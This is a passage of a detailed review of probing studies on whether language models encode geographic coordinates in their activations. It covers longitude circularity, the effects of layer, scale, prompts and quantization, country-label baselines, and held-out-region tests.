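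A flat map does not easily explain the Pacific result. Going east from Tokyo, longitude rises from 140 to 180, drops to −180 and rises again to −74 at Manhattan, so no linear longitude scale could put the whole arc in order. The middle of the Pacific has few cities that people read much about, so the arc probably consists mainly of an Asian and Australasian group and an American one. Separating the two groups alone would give a τ of about 0.5 at most, so the scores also ordered places within them. However, each text included the country, as in "Manhattan, United States", which may have helped. A C-shaped curve whose ends nearly meet would also fit the data. Feuerstein and colleagues conclude only that the model may capture the circular form of longitude, and they are working on a direct test.

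One way to do such a test is to have the probe predict a point on a sphere instead of two angles:

x = sin(lat), y = cos(lat) · sin(lon), z = cos(lat) · cos(lon)

Nearby places on either side of the 180° meridian then have nearly the same three numbers. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, used this approach for the night sky, where declination corresponds to latitude and right ascension to longitude. They put the names of 188 stars, constellations and other objects into 25 prompts such as "on star maps X lies beside" and recorded the last token's activation in seven models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They reduced the activations to a few principal components and predicted each object's position with a regression fitted to the others.

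In six of the seven models, R² peaked between 0.65 and 0.85 and the median error was as low as 12° to 21°, roughly the radius of a constellation or somewhat more. Berdnikov and Liokumovich compared a sphere with a flat chart by fitting the squared distance between the activations of every two objects as a weighted sum of squared differences in x, y, z, right ascension and declination. Since x and declination are almost interchangeable, the comparison depended on the other three. The weight for right ascension, the coordinate with the artificial jump, was zero or negative, while y and z together kept a clearly positive weight. Within the strongest eight components, the distances therefore fitted a sphere but not a flat chart.

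This geometry depended on the prompts, and the signal almost disappeared from those eight components with neutral ones such as "X was first observed by". The geometry is also much less precise than the coordinates the models can give in their answers. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked directly for coordinates, the models that reason before answering placed most objects other than constellations within 1° of their true positions. These models included gpt-oss-120b, the only model whose activations showed little sign of the sphere. A weak probe result is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

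Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) report in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that word embeddings, text embedding models and large language models all represent geographic maps as curved sheets. A curved sheet can still have edges, so the evidence that models bend the map is stronger than the evidence that they join its eastern and western ends.

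### Objects in a scene and places on an invented map

Other researchers have probed for positions unrelated to real geography. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) studies descriptions of where objects are relative to each other. The researchers trained linear and nonlinear probes to predict properties such as an object's position from a model's activations. As in Gurnee and Tegmark's comparison, a large advantage for the nonlinear probes would suggest that the encoding is not linear. The researchers conclude, as their title states, that it is linear. Such positions are probably easier to decode than a town's, because a description of a scene can state them.

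Linear probes can reveal how a model arranges spatial relations. For example, if the directions for "above" and "below" are opposite, the model's internal geometry matches the meaning of the words.

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, studied positions that no text states outright. They scattered 1,024 invented places over a 100 by 100 km square and trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on sentences that gave the distance and compass bearing from one place to another but never mentioned coordinates. They then fitted a small neural network to the last-layer activations for 90% of the place names and tested it on the other 10%.

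The probe's average error was 1.2 km when the model had trained on 80% of all pairs of places and 2.1 km when it had trained on 40%. Without this training, the error was 39 km, no better than guessing. Distances between activations, which can be measured without a probe, also correlated strongly with distances on the map. The model had therefore combined separate statements about pairs into a common layout. LSA and GloVe mostly failed to do this with the artificial texts of Avery and colleagues.

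The probe was nonlinear, so the result does not show that the layout was linear in the way Gurnee and Tegmark describe. The training data also included 80% of pairs, which gave each place an exact distance and bearing to about 800 others, far more than ordinary writing gives for any town.

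## How layer, model size, prompt and training change the decoded coordinates

A probe's accuracy depends on which layer it reads, how large the model is, what text surrounds the place name, and how developers trained and compressed the model. Some results seem to conflict, partly because researchers often changed several of these factors at once.

### From the lookup table to the last layer

Gurnee and Tegmark found that R² rose through the first half of the layers and then plateaued in both Llama-2 and Pythia. Their curves start at layer 1, so they do not show how much location information a name carries before the model processes it. Barenholtz added layer 0 for one model from each family. The table gives R² for latitude and longitude on held-out places.

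| Activation | Llama-2-7B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, last token | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.50 / 0.57 |
| Layer 0, average of all the name's tokens | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.60 |
| Layer 24, last token | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.76 / 0.79 |

Barenholtz chose layer 24, three-quarters of the way through both models, from ten layers by its accuracy on a validation set. At layer 0, the final piece of the name alone already scores about as high as GloVe, probably because spelling gives some information about location. The two models score almost the same at layer 0, so Llama-2's lead at layer 24 comes from how its layers process the name.

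In the early layers, the model joins the pieces of a name that the tokenizer has split. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces this idea to Elhage and colleagues, who in 2022 found neurons that responded to "Libertarian" although the tokenizer had split it into "Libert" and "arian". If a word has several pieces, attention can pass the signal from one to the next, as Busigin and Pinter found in layer 1 of Llama-2-7B. According to *From Tokens to Words* (2024), the MLPs output the representation of the whole word before it appears in the activation at the word's last token. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* found that this activation also loses information about the separate pieces in the early layers of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, for both multi-token words and names.

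Joining the pieces of a name cannot explain all of the rise in R², because the rise continues to about layer 16 in Llama-2-7B. Barenholtz's averages add only 0.02 to 0.04 to R², which also suggests that having all the pieces available is not enough. But an average is a poor substitute for a joined name, because a model that has recognised a town can retrieve what its training text said about it. Gurnee and Tegmark cite earlier research on how models recall facts, which found that MLPs in the early and middle layers add information about a subject at its last token. If each layer adds a little about a town's country, region or language, R² would rise gradually, as Gurnee and Tegmark observed. They expect the same components to be responsible for coordinates but did not test this.

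Other studies found more location information in later layers. Chen and colleagues reported this for GPT-Neo and DeBERTa, and Chu and colleagues usually got their lowest errors near the final layer. However, Chu and colleagues took activations from a different position in the text. They asked for the latitude and longitude of a described location, began the model's answer with the description and "is at", and used the activation at that point. The model is about to write coordinates there, so its last layers need the location. After a bare place name, the next token may well be a comma, which the last layers can predict without the location.

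### Model size and the amount of training text

In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) extended the test to much smaller models and many more model families. They put each name from Gurnee and Tegmark's world collection into the question "Where is X in the world?" and fitted a ridge regression to the model's representation of the name's last token. They reported results from each model's best layer, which was usually the last.

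R² rose with model size in GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, GPT-Neo and Llama-2, as well as in BERT and similar models. Even the smallest models produced a recognisable world map. Larger ones improved on every continent, although their errors still varied by region.

Performance depended on more than size. The large BERT, with 336 million parameters, did as well as a Pythia model three times its size. This may be because much of BERT's training text came from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the place names. When processing a name, BERT can also use the words "in the world?" that follow it, while Pythia can use only the text up to the name. Two multilingual families, XLM-R and mGPT, did worse than other models of similar size, although text in many languages presumably covers more of the world.

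Larger models have longer activations, which give a probe more weights to fit. To check whether this explained the gain, Godey and colleagues doubled the length of each activation by joining it to a copy of itself. The scores fell slightly, and they concluded that length alone was not responsible. But the check could hardly have come out otherwise. If a is the original activation, the longer probe computes

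w₁·a + w₂·a = (w₁ + w₂)·a

which is just an ordinary linear probe on a. The copy adds weights but no new formulas. A longer activation with distinct entries does add new formulas, and the check says nothing about those.

Barenholtz ran a stronger check by reducing every activation to 300 principal components, the same length as a GloVe vector. R² for Llama-2-7B fell from 0.88 to 0.86 for latitude and from 0.88 to 0.87 for longitude. R² for Pythia-2.8B fell from 0.76 to 0.74 for latitude and from 0.79 to 0.78 for longitude. The gap between the two models was almost unchanged when their probes had equal numbers of weights.

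That gap may be due more to training text than to model size. Gurnee and Tegmark suspected that the families differed because Llama-2 was trained on about 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on about 300 billion. Their largest Pythia model has 6.9 billion parameters, nearly as many as the smallest Llama-2, so size cannot explain the gap between those two. The families also learned from different texts, so the number of tokens may not be the whole explanation.

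Comparisons within a family isolate the effect of size better, because all the Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text, as were all the Llama-2 models. Larger models still did better, but the gain was modest at the top of the range, where R² for the world rose from 0.88 with Llama-2-7B to 0.91 with Llama-2-70B.

### Prompts that ask for a location

A model processes a place name before the text that follows it, so training favours activations useful for many possible continuations. Gurnee and Tegmark reasoned that asking for coordinates might therefore make little difference. They compared bare names with names that followed a question such as "What is the latitude and longitude of", and for American places they also tried questions that mentioned the United States or New York City. None of these questions changed R² much.

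Unhelpful text had a larger effect. Ten random tokens before the name lowered R² more than the researchers expected. Writing names entirely in capitals also lowered it, though less, probably because capitals break a name into unfamiliar pieces that are harder for the model to combine.

Decoupes and Guille (2026), in *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, got a different result for French towns. They tested 29 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, with 500 million to 72 billion parameters, on the 1,000 most populous municipalities in metropolitan France. Each model received three separate prompts per town: its name alone, a question about where it is, and a question asking for its coordinates. Both questions consistently made the towns' positions easier to decode than the name alone did. Asking for coordinates generally worked best, especially in French, with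 exceptions such as Llama 3.1 8B.

The two studies differed in several ways besides the prompts:

| | Gurnee and Tegmark | Decoupes and Guille |
|---|---|---|
| Layer for main results | 60% of the way through | Last |
| Places used to fit the probe | About 16,000 to 32,000 | 100 |
| Area | World, United States, New York City | Metropolitan France |
| Models | Llama-2 base models | 29 base and instruction-tuned models |

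The number of training places could matter a great deal. Ridge regression fits each principal component of the activations separately, and its penalty shrinks the contribution of a component by the factor

s² / (s² + λ)

where s² is the component's squared variation added up over all the training places. Suppose a component that carries location has an average squared variation of 0.1 per place, and λ is 100. With 32,000 places, s² is 3,200 and the factor is 0.97, so the probe uses nearly all of the component. With 100 places, s² is 10 and the factor is 0.09, so the probe almost ignores it.

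A question about location could make such components vary more without adding information. This would help a probe with 100 training places much more than one with 32,000. Berdnikov and Liokumovich's results for the night sky fit this explanation, because neutral prompts nearly removed star positions from the eight strongest components.

The choice of layer may also contribute. Later tokens draw on a name's activations in the earlier layers, but the activation after the last layer is used only to predict the next token. Location information present in the middle of the model can therefore fade by the end if the text doesn't require it, though a question might keep it active. This explanation is incomplete, because the token after the name in Decoupes and Guille's questions is a question mark, not a coordinate.

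Some French names, such as "Nice", "Tours" and "Lens", are also ambiguous because they are English words, and the phrase "the city of" shows that they are towns. Gurnee and Tegmark gave hints about New York to solve the same problem, but the hints hardly helped, so ambiguity is probably a smaller factor. The size of the area is also an unlikely explanation, because their questions made little difference at any of the three scales.

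The small training sample seems the most likely reason for the conflict, though fitting the probe to the last layer may also contribute. Fitting the French probe to a middle layer, and then to several hundred towns instead of 100, would show how much each matters.

### Compression and instruction tuning

Decoupes and Guille also tested how compression affects the decoded positions by comparing 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions. Developers normally store each of a model's weights in 16 bits. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer possible values to save memory, and using 4 bits allows only 16 different values within each small group of weights.

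In 16-bit models, the probes tended to become more accurate as the models grew from 500 million to 32 billion parameters. Compression to 4 bits consistently made the probes less accurate. Llama models with 70 billion parameters and Qwen models with 72 billion, compressed to 4 bits, did no better than 16-bit models with 7 or 14 billion, and sometimes did worse. Decoupes and Guille could not test these largest models uncompressed because the models did not fit on the available graphics processor. They also used only one compression method, and methods that adjust the rounding to sample data might reduce accuracy less. For someone with a fixed amount of memory, they recommend the largest model that fits without compression.

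Instruction tuning had less consistent effects. In the Llama family, probes worked better on base models than on instruction-tuned ones. In the Mistral and Qwen families, there was no significant difference, except for the first version of Mistral-7B. The probe results therefore don't fully support the paper's general advice to avoid instruction-tuned models for geographic information.

Accuracy may drop in Llama because tuning removes some of the geographic information, or because it keeps the information in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Decoupes and Guille say nonlinear probes would be needed to tell which explanation is right. Training aimed at locations can have the opposite effect. Chu and colleagues' nonlinear probes became more accurate after the models were trained on Airbnb descriptions.

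### Coordinates in written answers

A probe can find location information in a model that cannot answer questions about that information. Decoupes and Guille therefore also asked each model to write the coordinates of the 1,000 towns, extracted the numbers automatically, and measured how far each answer was from the town's true position. They excluded any version of a model that gave unusable answers for more than 250 towns.

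The base version of Mistral-Small, which has 24 billion parameters, had the lowest mean error, at 87 km. Among the larger models, base versions generally gave more accurate coordinates than instruction-tuned ones, though the 32-billion-parameter Qwen was an exception. Below 7 billion parameters, only instruction-tuned models gave enough usable answers to score. The compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama models also gave too few usable answers.

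In western France, where longitudes are negative, some Mistral and Llama models systematically left out the minus sign. They gave roughly the right number of degrees, but the missing sign reflected towns across the Greenwich meridian. Brest, for example, lies at 48.4° north and 4.5° west, so without the minus sign it moves about 660 km east, into Champagne. The error grows with distance from the meridian, so the towns at the tip of Brittany moved furthest.

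An error of this kind may lie only in how the model writes the coordinate, since the number of degrees is about right, so it does not show that the model places Brest in eastern France. A linear probe on the same model avoids the problem because it computes a number directly. Part of the poor performance of small models also comes from the scoring, because models with 7 billion parameters or fewer sometimes wrote unusual characters that made the extraction program cut coordinates to whole degrees. This can shift a town by up to about 110 km in latitude alone.

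### Images, captions and questions

*Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues, 2026) studies what text contributes by using linear probes to predict where photographs were taken. It compares models trained only on images, models such as CLIP that learn to match images with captions, and multimodal models that feed an image into a language model. The photographs came from a collection of famous landmarks and from 40 groups of Flickr pictures, with 5,000 images from each source.

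Models trained on text did better than image-only models. Their R² reached about 0.8 for landmarks and street scenes, and the larger ones averaged above 0.4 across all the groups, while most image-only models averaged below 0.3. Close-ups of objects and food were hard for every model. Pictures of signs and writing were useful only to models trained on text, which suggests these models used the words in the picture.

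CLIP and the image-only models trained on different images, so Locatelli and colleagues also compared models that trained on the same collection. MetaCLIP learned from the images and their captions, while the Web-SSL models learned from the images alone, using either DINO or MAE. DINO trains a model to represent different views of an image in the same way, and MAE trains it to fill in hidden parts of an image. The table gives R² for landmarks.

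| Parameters | MetaCLIP (images and captions) | Web-SSL DINO (images) | Web-SSL MAE (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 million | 0.53 | – | – |
| 300 million | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 600 million | 0.73 | – | – |
| 1 billion | – | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| 7 billion | – | 0.56 | – |

The large advantage of captions at 300 million parameters may partly reflect longer training, since MetaCLIP trained for 12.8 billion steps and the image-only models of that size for 2 billion. The largest DINO model is a fairer comparison because it trained for 8 billion steps and used more computing power overall. It still scored well below a MetaCLIP model less than a tenth of its size. Captions probably help because many of them name the place in the picture. The image-only DINO models also improved steadily with size, so captions are not the only possible source of this information.

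The results from multimodal models are also relevant to the disagreement about prompts. When the models received an image without any text, R² stopped rising in the later layers, and in Gemma 3 it fell, in some cases below zero. When Locatelli and colleagues added a request to guess the latitude and longitude, R² fell much less in Gemma 3, rose through the language layers of LLaVA, and reached as high as 0.88 for landmarks in Qwen2.5. Adding twenty random tokens instead gave no such improvement, so the content of the request mattered.

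This supports the idea that location information can fade in the last layers unless the text requires it, as may have happened with the bare names of French towns. The evidence for the towns is indirect, because Locatelli and colleagues read the last token of the whole prompt, where the model was about to answer, while Decoupes and Guille read the last token of the town's name.

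## Whether probes read position or only country and word association

A probe can reach an R² above 0.9 even if the model has no map. Gurnee and Tegmark expected Llama-2 to have a separate feature for each country, with directions almost at right angles to one another, so that a probe can read one without picking up the others. If each feature is a marker that equals 1 for places in the country and 0 for all other places, a probe can compute

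latitude ≈ w(France) · m(France) + w(Norway) · m(Norway) + w(Egypt) · m(Egypt) + …

where each m is a marker and each w is the average latitude of that country's places in the training data. Longitude works the same way. This probe puts every place at the centre of its country.

Six cities are enough to show how well such a probe can score.

| City | True latitude | Country mean | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
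| Lille | 50.6 | 46.95 | 3.65 |
| Marseille | 43.3 | 46.95 | 3.65 |
| Oslo | 59.9 | 64.75 | 4.85 |
| Tromsø | 69.6 | 64.75 | 4.85 |
| Cairo | 30.0 | 27.05 | 2.95 |
| Aswan | 24.1 | 27.05 | 2.95 |

The squared errors add up to 91.1, and the squared deviations from the overall mean of 46.25° add up to 1,513.9, so R² is 1 − 91.1/1,513.9, or about 0.94. But the probe misses each city by roughly 330 to 540 km. It also cannot tell which of two cities in the same country is farther north, because it predicts the same latitude for Lille and Marseille, and for Oslo and Tromsø.

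The real data give similar results. Barenholtz applied a country-mean predictor to 6,690 places from Gurnee and Tegmark's world collection and got an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the Llama-2 probes. Nearly all the variation in the coordinates lies between countries, so a high worldwide R² is weak evidence that a probe has found anything finer than the country.

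### Countries left out of the probe's training

If a probe has only country markers to use, it predicts the same latitude for every city in a country missing from the training data. Suppose a researcher fits the probe only to the French and Egyptian cities. Norway's marker is then 0 for every training city, so ridge regression gives it a weight of 0. The probe puts both Oslo and Tromsø at 37.0°, the average latitude of the four training cities.

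Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test by fitting a series of probes, each with one country left out of the training data. They did the same with American states and New York boroughs. The table gives the average proximity error for places in a block (a country, state or borough), first with the block in the training data and then without it.

| Model | Countries | American states | New York boroughs |
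|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.071 → 0.170 | 0.144 → 0.192 | 0.331 → 0.473 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.068 → 0.156 | 0.144 → 0.189 | 0.319 → 0.470 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.071 → 0.164 | 0.121 → 0.188 | 0.262 → 0.433 |

The errors for countries more than doubled but stayed far below the chance level of 0.5. The probes tended to put a country left out of training in the right direction but not in the right place, judging by the angle between its true and predicted centres. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. They noted that a hierarchy of markers could also explain the result.

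In the six-city example, suppose the model marks continents as well as countries. France and Norway share the marker for Europe, so a probe that has learned that France lies north of Egypt will correctly move its predictions for the Norwegian cities north, from 37.0° towards France's 47.0°. The predictions are still at least 18 degrees too far south on average, and Oslo and Tromsø still get the same predicted latitude.

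Comparing the held-out scores with the chance level of 0.5 also makes them look better than they are. That level applies to random predictions, but a probe with no information about a missing country would place it near the average location in the training data. For the world collection, that average is probably in North Africa. Most places in Europe are closer to a French town than that, but few places elsewhere are. By Barenholtz's count, about 29% of the places with a known continent are in Europe, so the town's proximity error would be about 0.3. A probe with information about only the continent would place the town near the middle of Europe. If half of the European predictions were closer to the town than that, its error would be about 0.15. This is a rough estimate for one country, but it suggests that continent markers could account for most of the drop from 0.5 to 0.164.

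American states are a better test because a marker for the United States cannot separate them. The error for a missing state rose only to 0.19, so the activations must contain something that neighbouring states share. This could be position or a regional label such as "New England". For missing boroughs, the two smaller models were close to chance.

### Marcus and Ruder on the 2023 result

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to Gurnee and Tegmark's paper in 2023. He argued that a correlation between activations and locations is no substitute for a map, though he did not dispute the measurements. He wrote that you don't need a large language model to discover that Dallas and Austin both appear in sentences about Texas. He also pointed out that the paper's world plot puts dozens of cities in the Atlantic, a mistake no competent person would make.

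Cities that a probe places in the ocean are weaker evidence than they seem, because the probe can put a city there even if the model does not. A linear probe averages the locations that an activation mixes together. Birmingham in England is at 52.5° north, 1.9° west, and Birmingham in Alabama is at 33.5° north, 86.8° west. If a model's activation for "Birmingham" were an even blend of the two, the probe would output 43.0° north, 44.4° west, in the middle of the North Atlantic. Ridge regression also pulls uncertain predictions towards the average of the training data, which moves American cities east, over the ocean.

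Marcus also quoted the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who proposed asking the model for the distance between a city that the probe misplaces and one that it places correctly. Davis argued that if the answer does not follow from the misplaced position, as he expected, the model is not using the map that the probe finds. However, a correct distance might only mean that the probe misread the activation, so the test would need cities that a more accurate probe also misplaces. Interventions, such as those of Chen and colleagues, can test whether models use these positions at all.

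Davis also objected that the probe treats longitude as a straight line, but researchers can choose other coordinates. The forum post *There is a globe in your LLM* repeated the experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model but predicted points in three dimensions. The average error was 535 miles (about 860 km), measured in a straight line through the Earth. The main objection still applies, because a probe can add up country markers weighted by three coordinates as easily as by two. The post also dropped about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model had named the wrong country for them, leaving places for which country information was especially reliable.

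In *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, the natural language processing researcher Sebastian Ruder made a related criticism, calling the finding unsurprising because word embeddings had long solved analogies such as "Paris − France + Italy = Rome" and earlier systems had produced map-like layouts of places. He also did not think that spatial information appears only in models above a certain size. Consistent with this, Godey and colleagues later obtained recognisable world maps from very small models. Ruder concluded that claims about new models need baselines from older models tested on the same tasks.

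Gurnee and Tegmark had cited several studies of this kind but noted their small samples and fairly weak correlations. It was still unclear how well the older methods would do on tens of thousands of places.

### Static vectors for the same places

The latest version of Barenholtz's study fits the same kind of probe to static word vectors and language models, using Gurnee and Tegmark's places. An earlier version used 100 large cities and reported an R² of 0.66 to 0.87 for static word vectors. On the full collection, the R² for averaged word vectors was lower, between 0.47 and 0.59. Large cities are an easier test because newspapers and encyclopedias mention them often and their names are less often ambiguous.

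The next table covers the 5,984 test places that have a Wikipedia2Vec entity vector. FastText is a set of static embeddings that uses pieces of words as well as whole words. Paired figures give latitude first, then longitude.

| Representation | R² | Within-country correlation | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the name's words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| fastText, average | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.12 / 0.08 | 3,038 km |
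| Wikipedia2Vec, average | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

Entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B on R² (difference 0.00, 95% interval −0.09 to 0.05) and fall 0.11 short of Llama-2-7B (interval 0.07 to 0.24). Much of the apparent map reported in 2023 can therefore come from fixed word associations, provided that ambiguous names such as Bloomington have already been matched to the right place.

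These associations can involve words that don't describe location. Barenholtz searched for the words whose GloVe vectors were most similar to those of place names further east, west, north or south. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", presumably because Britain, India and Australia all lie east of the Americas. Names of western places were closer to "ucla" and "purdue", both American universities, and names of southern places were closer to "dengue". Similarity to a single word correlated with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45. Country names mattered more than most other words, but removing the 20 directions that best captured them lowered R² by only about 0.09. The rest of the information was spread across the vocabulary.

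Llama-2's lead over GloVe comes mainly from sorting places into countries. Within continents, its predictions correlated with true latitude at 0.80, compared with 0.33 for GloVe, but the country-mean predictor reached 0.92. Barenholtz then replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for that place's true country. This removed all ordering within countries, yet R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, because the probe's scatter within countries had outweighed the benefit of its correct ordering.

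The comparison favours the static vectors in other ways. Entity vectors are already matched to the right place, and they were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the collection. Barenholtz therefore presents them as proof that associations can be enough, not as a fair competitor to the language models. Places with an entity vector are also easier in general. Llama-2-7B's R² was 0.89 and 0.90 on them but only 0.70 and 0.71 on the places without one.

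The other static vectors have the opposite handicap. Averaging ignores word order, so their scores probably understate what associations can provide.

The size of the models tested is a larger limitation. The largest one Barenholtz ran was Llama-2-7B, a tenth the size of Llama-2-70B, and a finer map could appear in larger models without contradicting these results. Gurnee and Tegmark's own tests show little sign of one up to 70 billion parameters, since Llama-2-70B did no better than the 13-billion-parameter version on countries left out of the probe's training data.

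The language models' advantage over entity vectors is larger when measured in kilometres than in R². Llama-2's median error is 758 km, less than a third of the median for entity vectors. Better sorting into countries could explain much of this gap, because a town placed in the wrong country can be thousands of kilometres off. A median error of 758 km is no better than the errors from using the country mean as the guess for each of the six cities, though it would be impressive for places in Russia or Canada.

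Whether such a model has "learned" its geography depends partly on the definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose one. Let x be a network's input, f(x) its activations and g a simple function, such as a linear probe, that reads some aspect of the world from them. The network has learned a world model only if no comparably simple function h reads the same thing straight from the input:

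h(x) = g(f(x))

Li and colleagues use geography as an example. If co-occurrence statistics in the data already contain a linear model of the world, finding one inside the network does not show that the network constructed it. They say more work is needed before Gurnee and Tegmark's result counts as evidence of a learned world model.

Whether probes read position or only word association depends on what counts as the model's input. If the input is the tokens, Llama-2 has learned a good deal, since linear probes on its token embeddings reach an R² of only about 0.5 to 0.6. If the input is the co-occurrence statistics of the training text, the case is much weaker, because the entity vectors recover most of the same information. The second standard is harder for any text-trained model to meet, since everything it learns about places comes from patterns in text. *Symmetry in language statistics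 shapes the geometry of model representations* derives map-like geometry from co-occurrence itself, which would make word association a source of maps as well as a rival explanation for the probe results.

### Order inside countries after removing the country

If the activations contained only country markers, nothing geographic would remain once the markers were gone. Barenholtz tested this by giving each place a code with one entry per country, 1 for its own and 0 for the rest. A ridge regression predicted the activations from this code, and Barenholtz subtracted the prediction:

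remaining activation = activation − part predicted from country

This is close to subtracting the average activation for each country. It removed only a fifth to a quarter of the variation in the activations, but R² for coordinates fell to 0.01 or less. A new probe fitted to what remained could still order places within countries. The table gives its correlations for latitude and longitude.

| Removed from the activations | Llama-2-7B | Pythia-2.8B |
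|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.20 / 0.12 |
| Country | 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.47 / 0.49 |
| Country and random directions | 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.46 / 0.49 |
| Country and what static vectors predict | 0.46 / 0.39 | 0.37 / 0.34 |

Removing country information raises the correlation because it changes which errors the probe is fitted to reduce. A probe on the full activations is fitted to minimise total error, which comes mostly from differences between countries, so its weights separate Norway from Egypt even if they misplace Oslo relative to Tromsø. Without country information, the only errors left to reduce are those within countries.

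An R² of 0.01 is also compatible with a correlation of 0.55. That correlation accounts for about 30% of the variance in latitude within countries, but only 4% of the total variance lies within countries, so it accounts for about 1% of the total (0.3 × 0.04).

The correlations rule out the simplest version of the country-marker objection, because both models contain information about where places lie inside a country. The standard probe makes poor use of this information, and static vectors account for some of it but not most. Removing what static vectors predict lowered Llama-2's correlations to 0.46 and 0.39. This drop was larger than the drop from removing random directions with the same amount of variation, by 0.03 to 0.13 for latitude and 0.04 to 0.17 for longitude (95% intervals).

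What remains may not be a map, however. The code contained countries but not states or provinces, which many of the names mention, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". A model with a marker for each American state could order American places well without a map. The United States, Canada and Russia also strongly influence the overall correlation, since their places are spread over the widest range. The static vectors came from words rather than identified places. Entity vectors order places within countries better than GloVe does, so they might have removed more.

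### Continents left out of the probe's training

Barenholtz also held out whole continents, a harder test than holding out countries. The table gives the median error in degrees of latitude and longitude for each held-out continent, then R² for all five sets of predictions together. The last row is for random splits of the same places.

| Held out | Llama-2-7B | Pythia-2.8B | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
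| Africa | 19.5 / 16.9 | 17.5 / 25.8 | 24.7 / 32.9 |
| Americas | 26.6 / 152.5 | 18.9 / 142.3 | 19.1 / 141.9 |
| Asia | 6.5 / 70.3 | 9.0 / 63.2 | 12.0 / 76.9 |
| Europe | 34.4 / 23.6 | 39.7 / 26.0 | 37.8 / 38.7 |
| Oceania | 54.4 / 147.8 | 45.4 / 181.0 | 61.2 / 168.2 |
| R², all continents | −0.22 / −0.64 | −0.31 / −0.74 | −0.52 / −0.89 |
| Random split | 3 / 8 | 5 / 13 | 12 / 34 |

The Llama-2 probe could barely locate Oceania. Its errors there were about as large as placing Sydney, at 34° south and 151° east, near the Greenwich meridian at 20° north. Entity vectors also failed, with an R² of −0.03 for latitude and −0.68 for longitude. The language models did modestly better than GloVe overall, but Llama-2 did worse than GloVe on both coordinates for the Americas.

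These results appear to contradict Gurnee and Tegmark's, whose probes did far better than chance on countries left out of training. Part of the difference is how much was left out. A probe trained without France can still place it near Belgium, Spain and Switzerland, which are in the training data and share many associations with it, but a probe trained without any of Europe has no such neighbours in its training data.

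The two studies also measured success differently. Proximity error depends on how many other predictions fall closer to a place, so the predictions for a whole country can shift by several hundred kilometres and still be closer to the true locations than most others. R² compares the squared errors with the spread of the true values. Suppose a probe that has never seen Norway puts Oslo at 47° and Tromsø at 50°. The order is right and both are north of most other places. But the squared errors add up to about 551, while the squared deviations of the two true latitudes from their mean add up to only 47. R² within Norway would be 1 − 551/47, or about −10.7. Barenholtz avoided this problem by pooling all five continents before computing R².

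Even a pooled R² can be negative when a probe does better than an uninformed guess. R² is zero for guessing the mean of all the places, including those the probe has not seen. The mean of the training places is a worse guess, because leaving out a northern group moves it south, away from that group. In the six-city example, if each of the three countries is left out in turn and the guess is always the mean of the other four cities, R² is −1.17.

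Probes' failure on continents left out of training counts most clearly against a map in which one direction in the activations runs from south to north across the whole world and another from west to east. A probe could learn such directions from four continents and apply them to the fifth. With Gurnee and Tegmark's conjectured mesh of reference points, a probe would fail this test even if the mesh were very precise. If the model represents Sydney by its relation to reference points in Australia, a probe trained without Oceania has never learned where those points are. A probe that reads country markers would fail for the same reason. So leaving out continents cannot distinguish a mesh from a set of labels, and leaving out countries cannot distinguish it from a hierarchy of labels.

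### Tests that would separate a map from labels

A more telling test would examine how a probe arranges places inside a country left out of its training data. A researcher could fit a probe without France, then align the predicted positions of French towns with the real ones by bidimensional regression, the method psychologists used for their layouts of American cities. If the probe relied only on markers for France and Europe, it would put all the towns in one spot. If it also used regional markers, it would produce a few clusters, which the researcher could check for by measuring the order of towns within a single region.

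Barenholtz proposes testing probes on places whose location differs from what their names and associated words suggest. Stanley, the capital of the Falkland Islands, is British in its language and institutions but lies off the coast of Argentina. A probe that reads associations should place Stanley closer to Britain than it is, while one that reads position should not. One town is weak evidence, since a model may have learned that the Falklands are in the South Atlantic, but consistent errors towards the associated country across many overseas territories and exclaves would be informative.

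Replacing city names with invented ones removes the old associations. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with random codes such as "City 50337". They trained GPT-3.5 further on distances and compass directions between the coded cities and known ones, all at least 2,000 km away, so that it could not identify a city from its neighbours. When asked which city a code stood for, the model named the right one 56% of the time. Its estimates of distances to other faraway cities had an average error of 283 km, compared with about 180 km for GPT-4.

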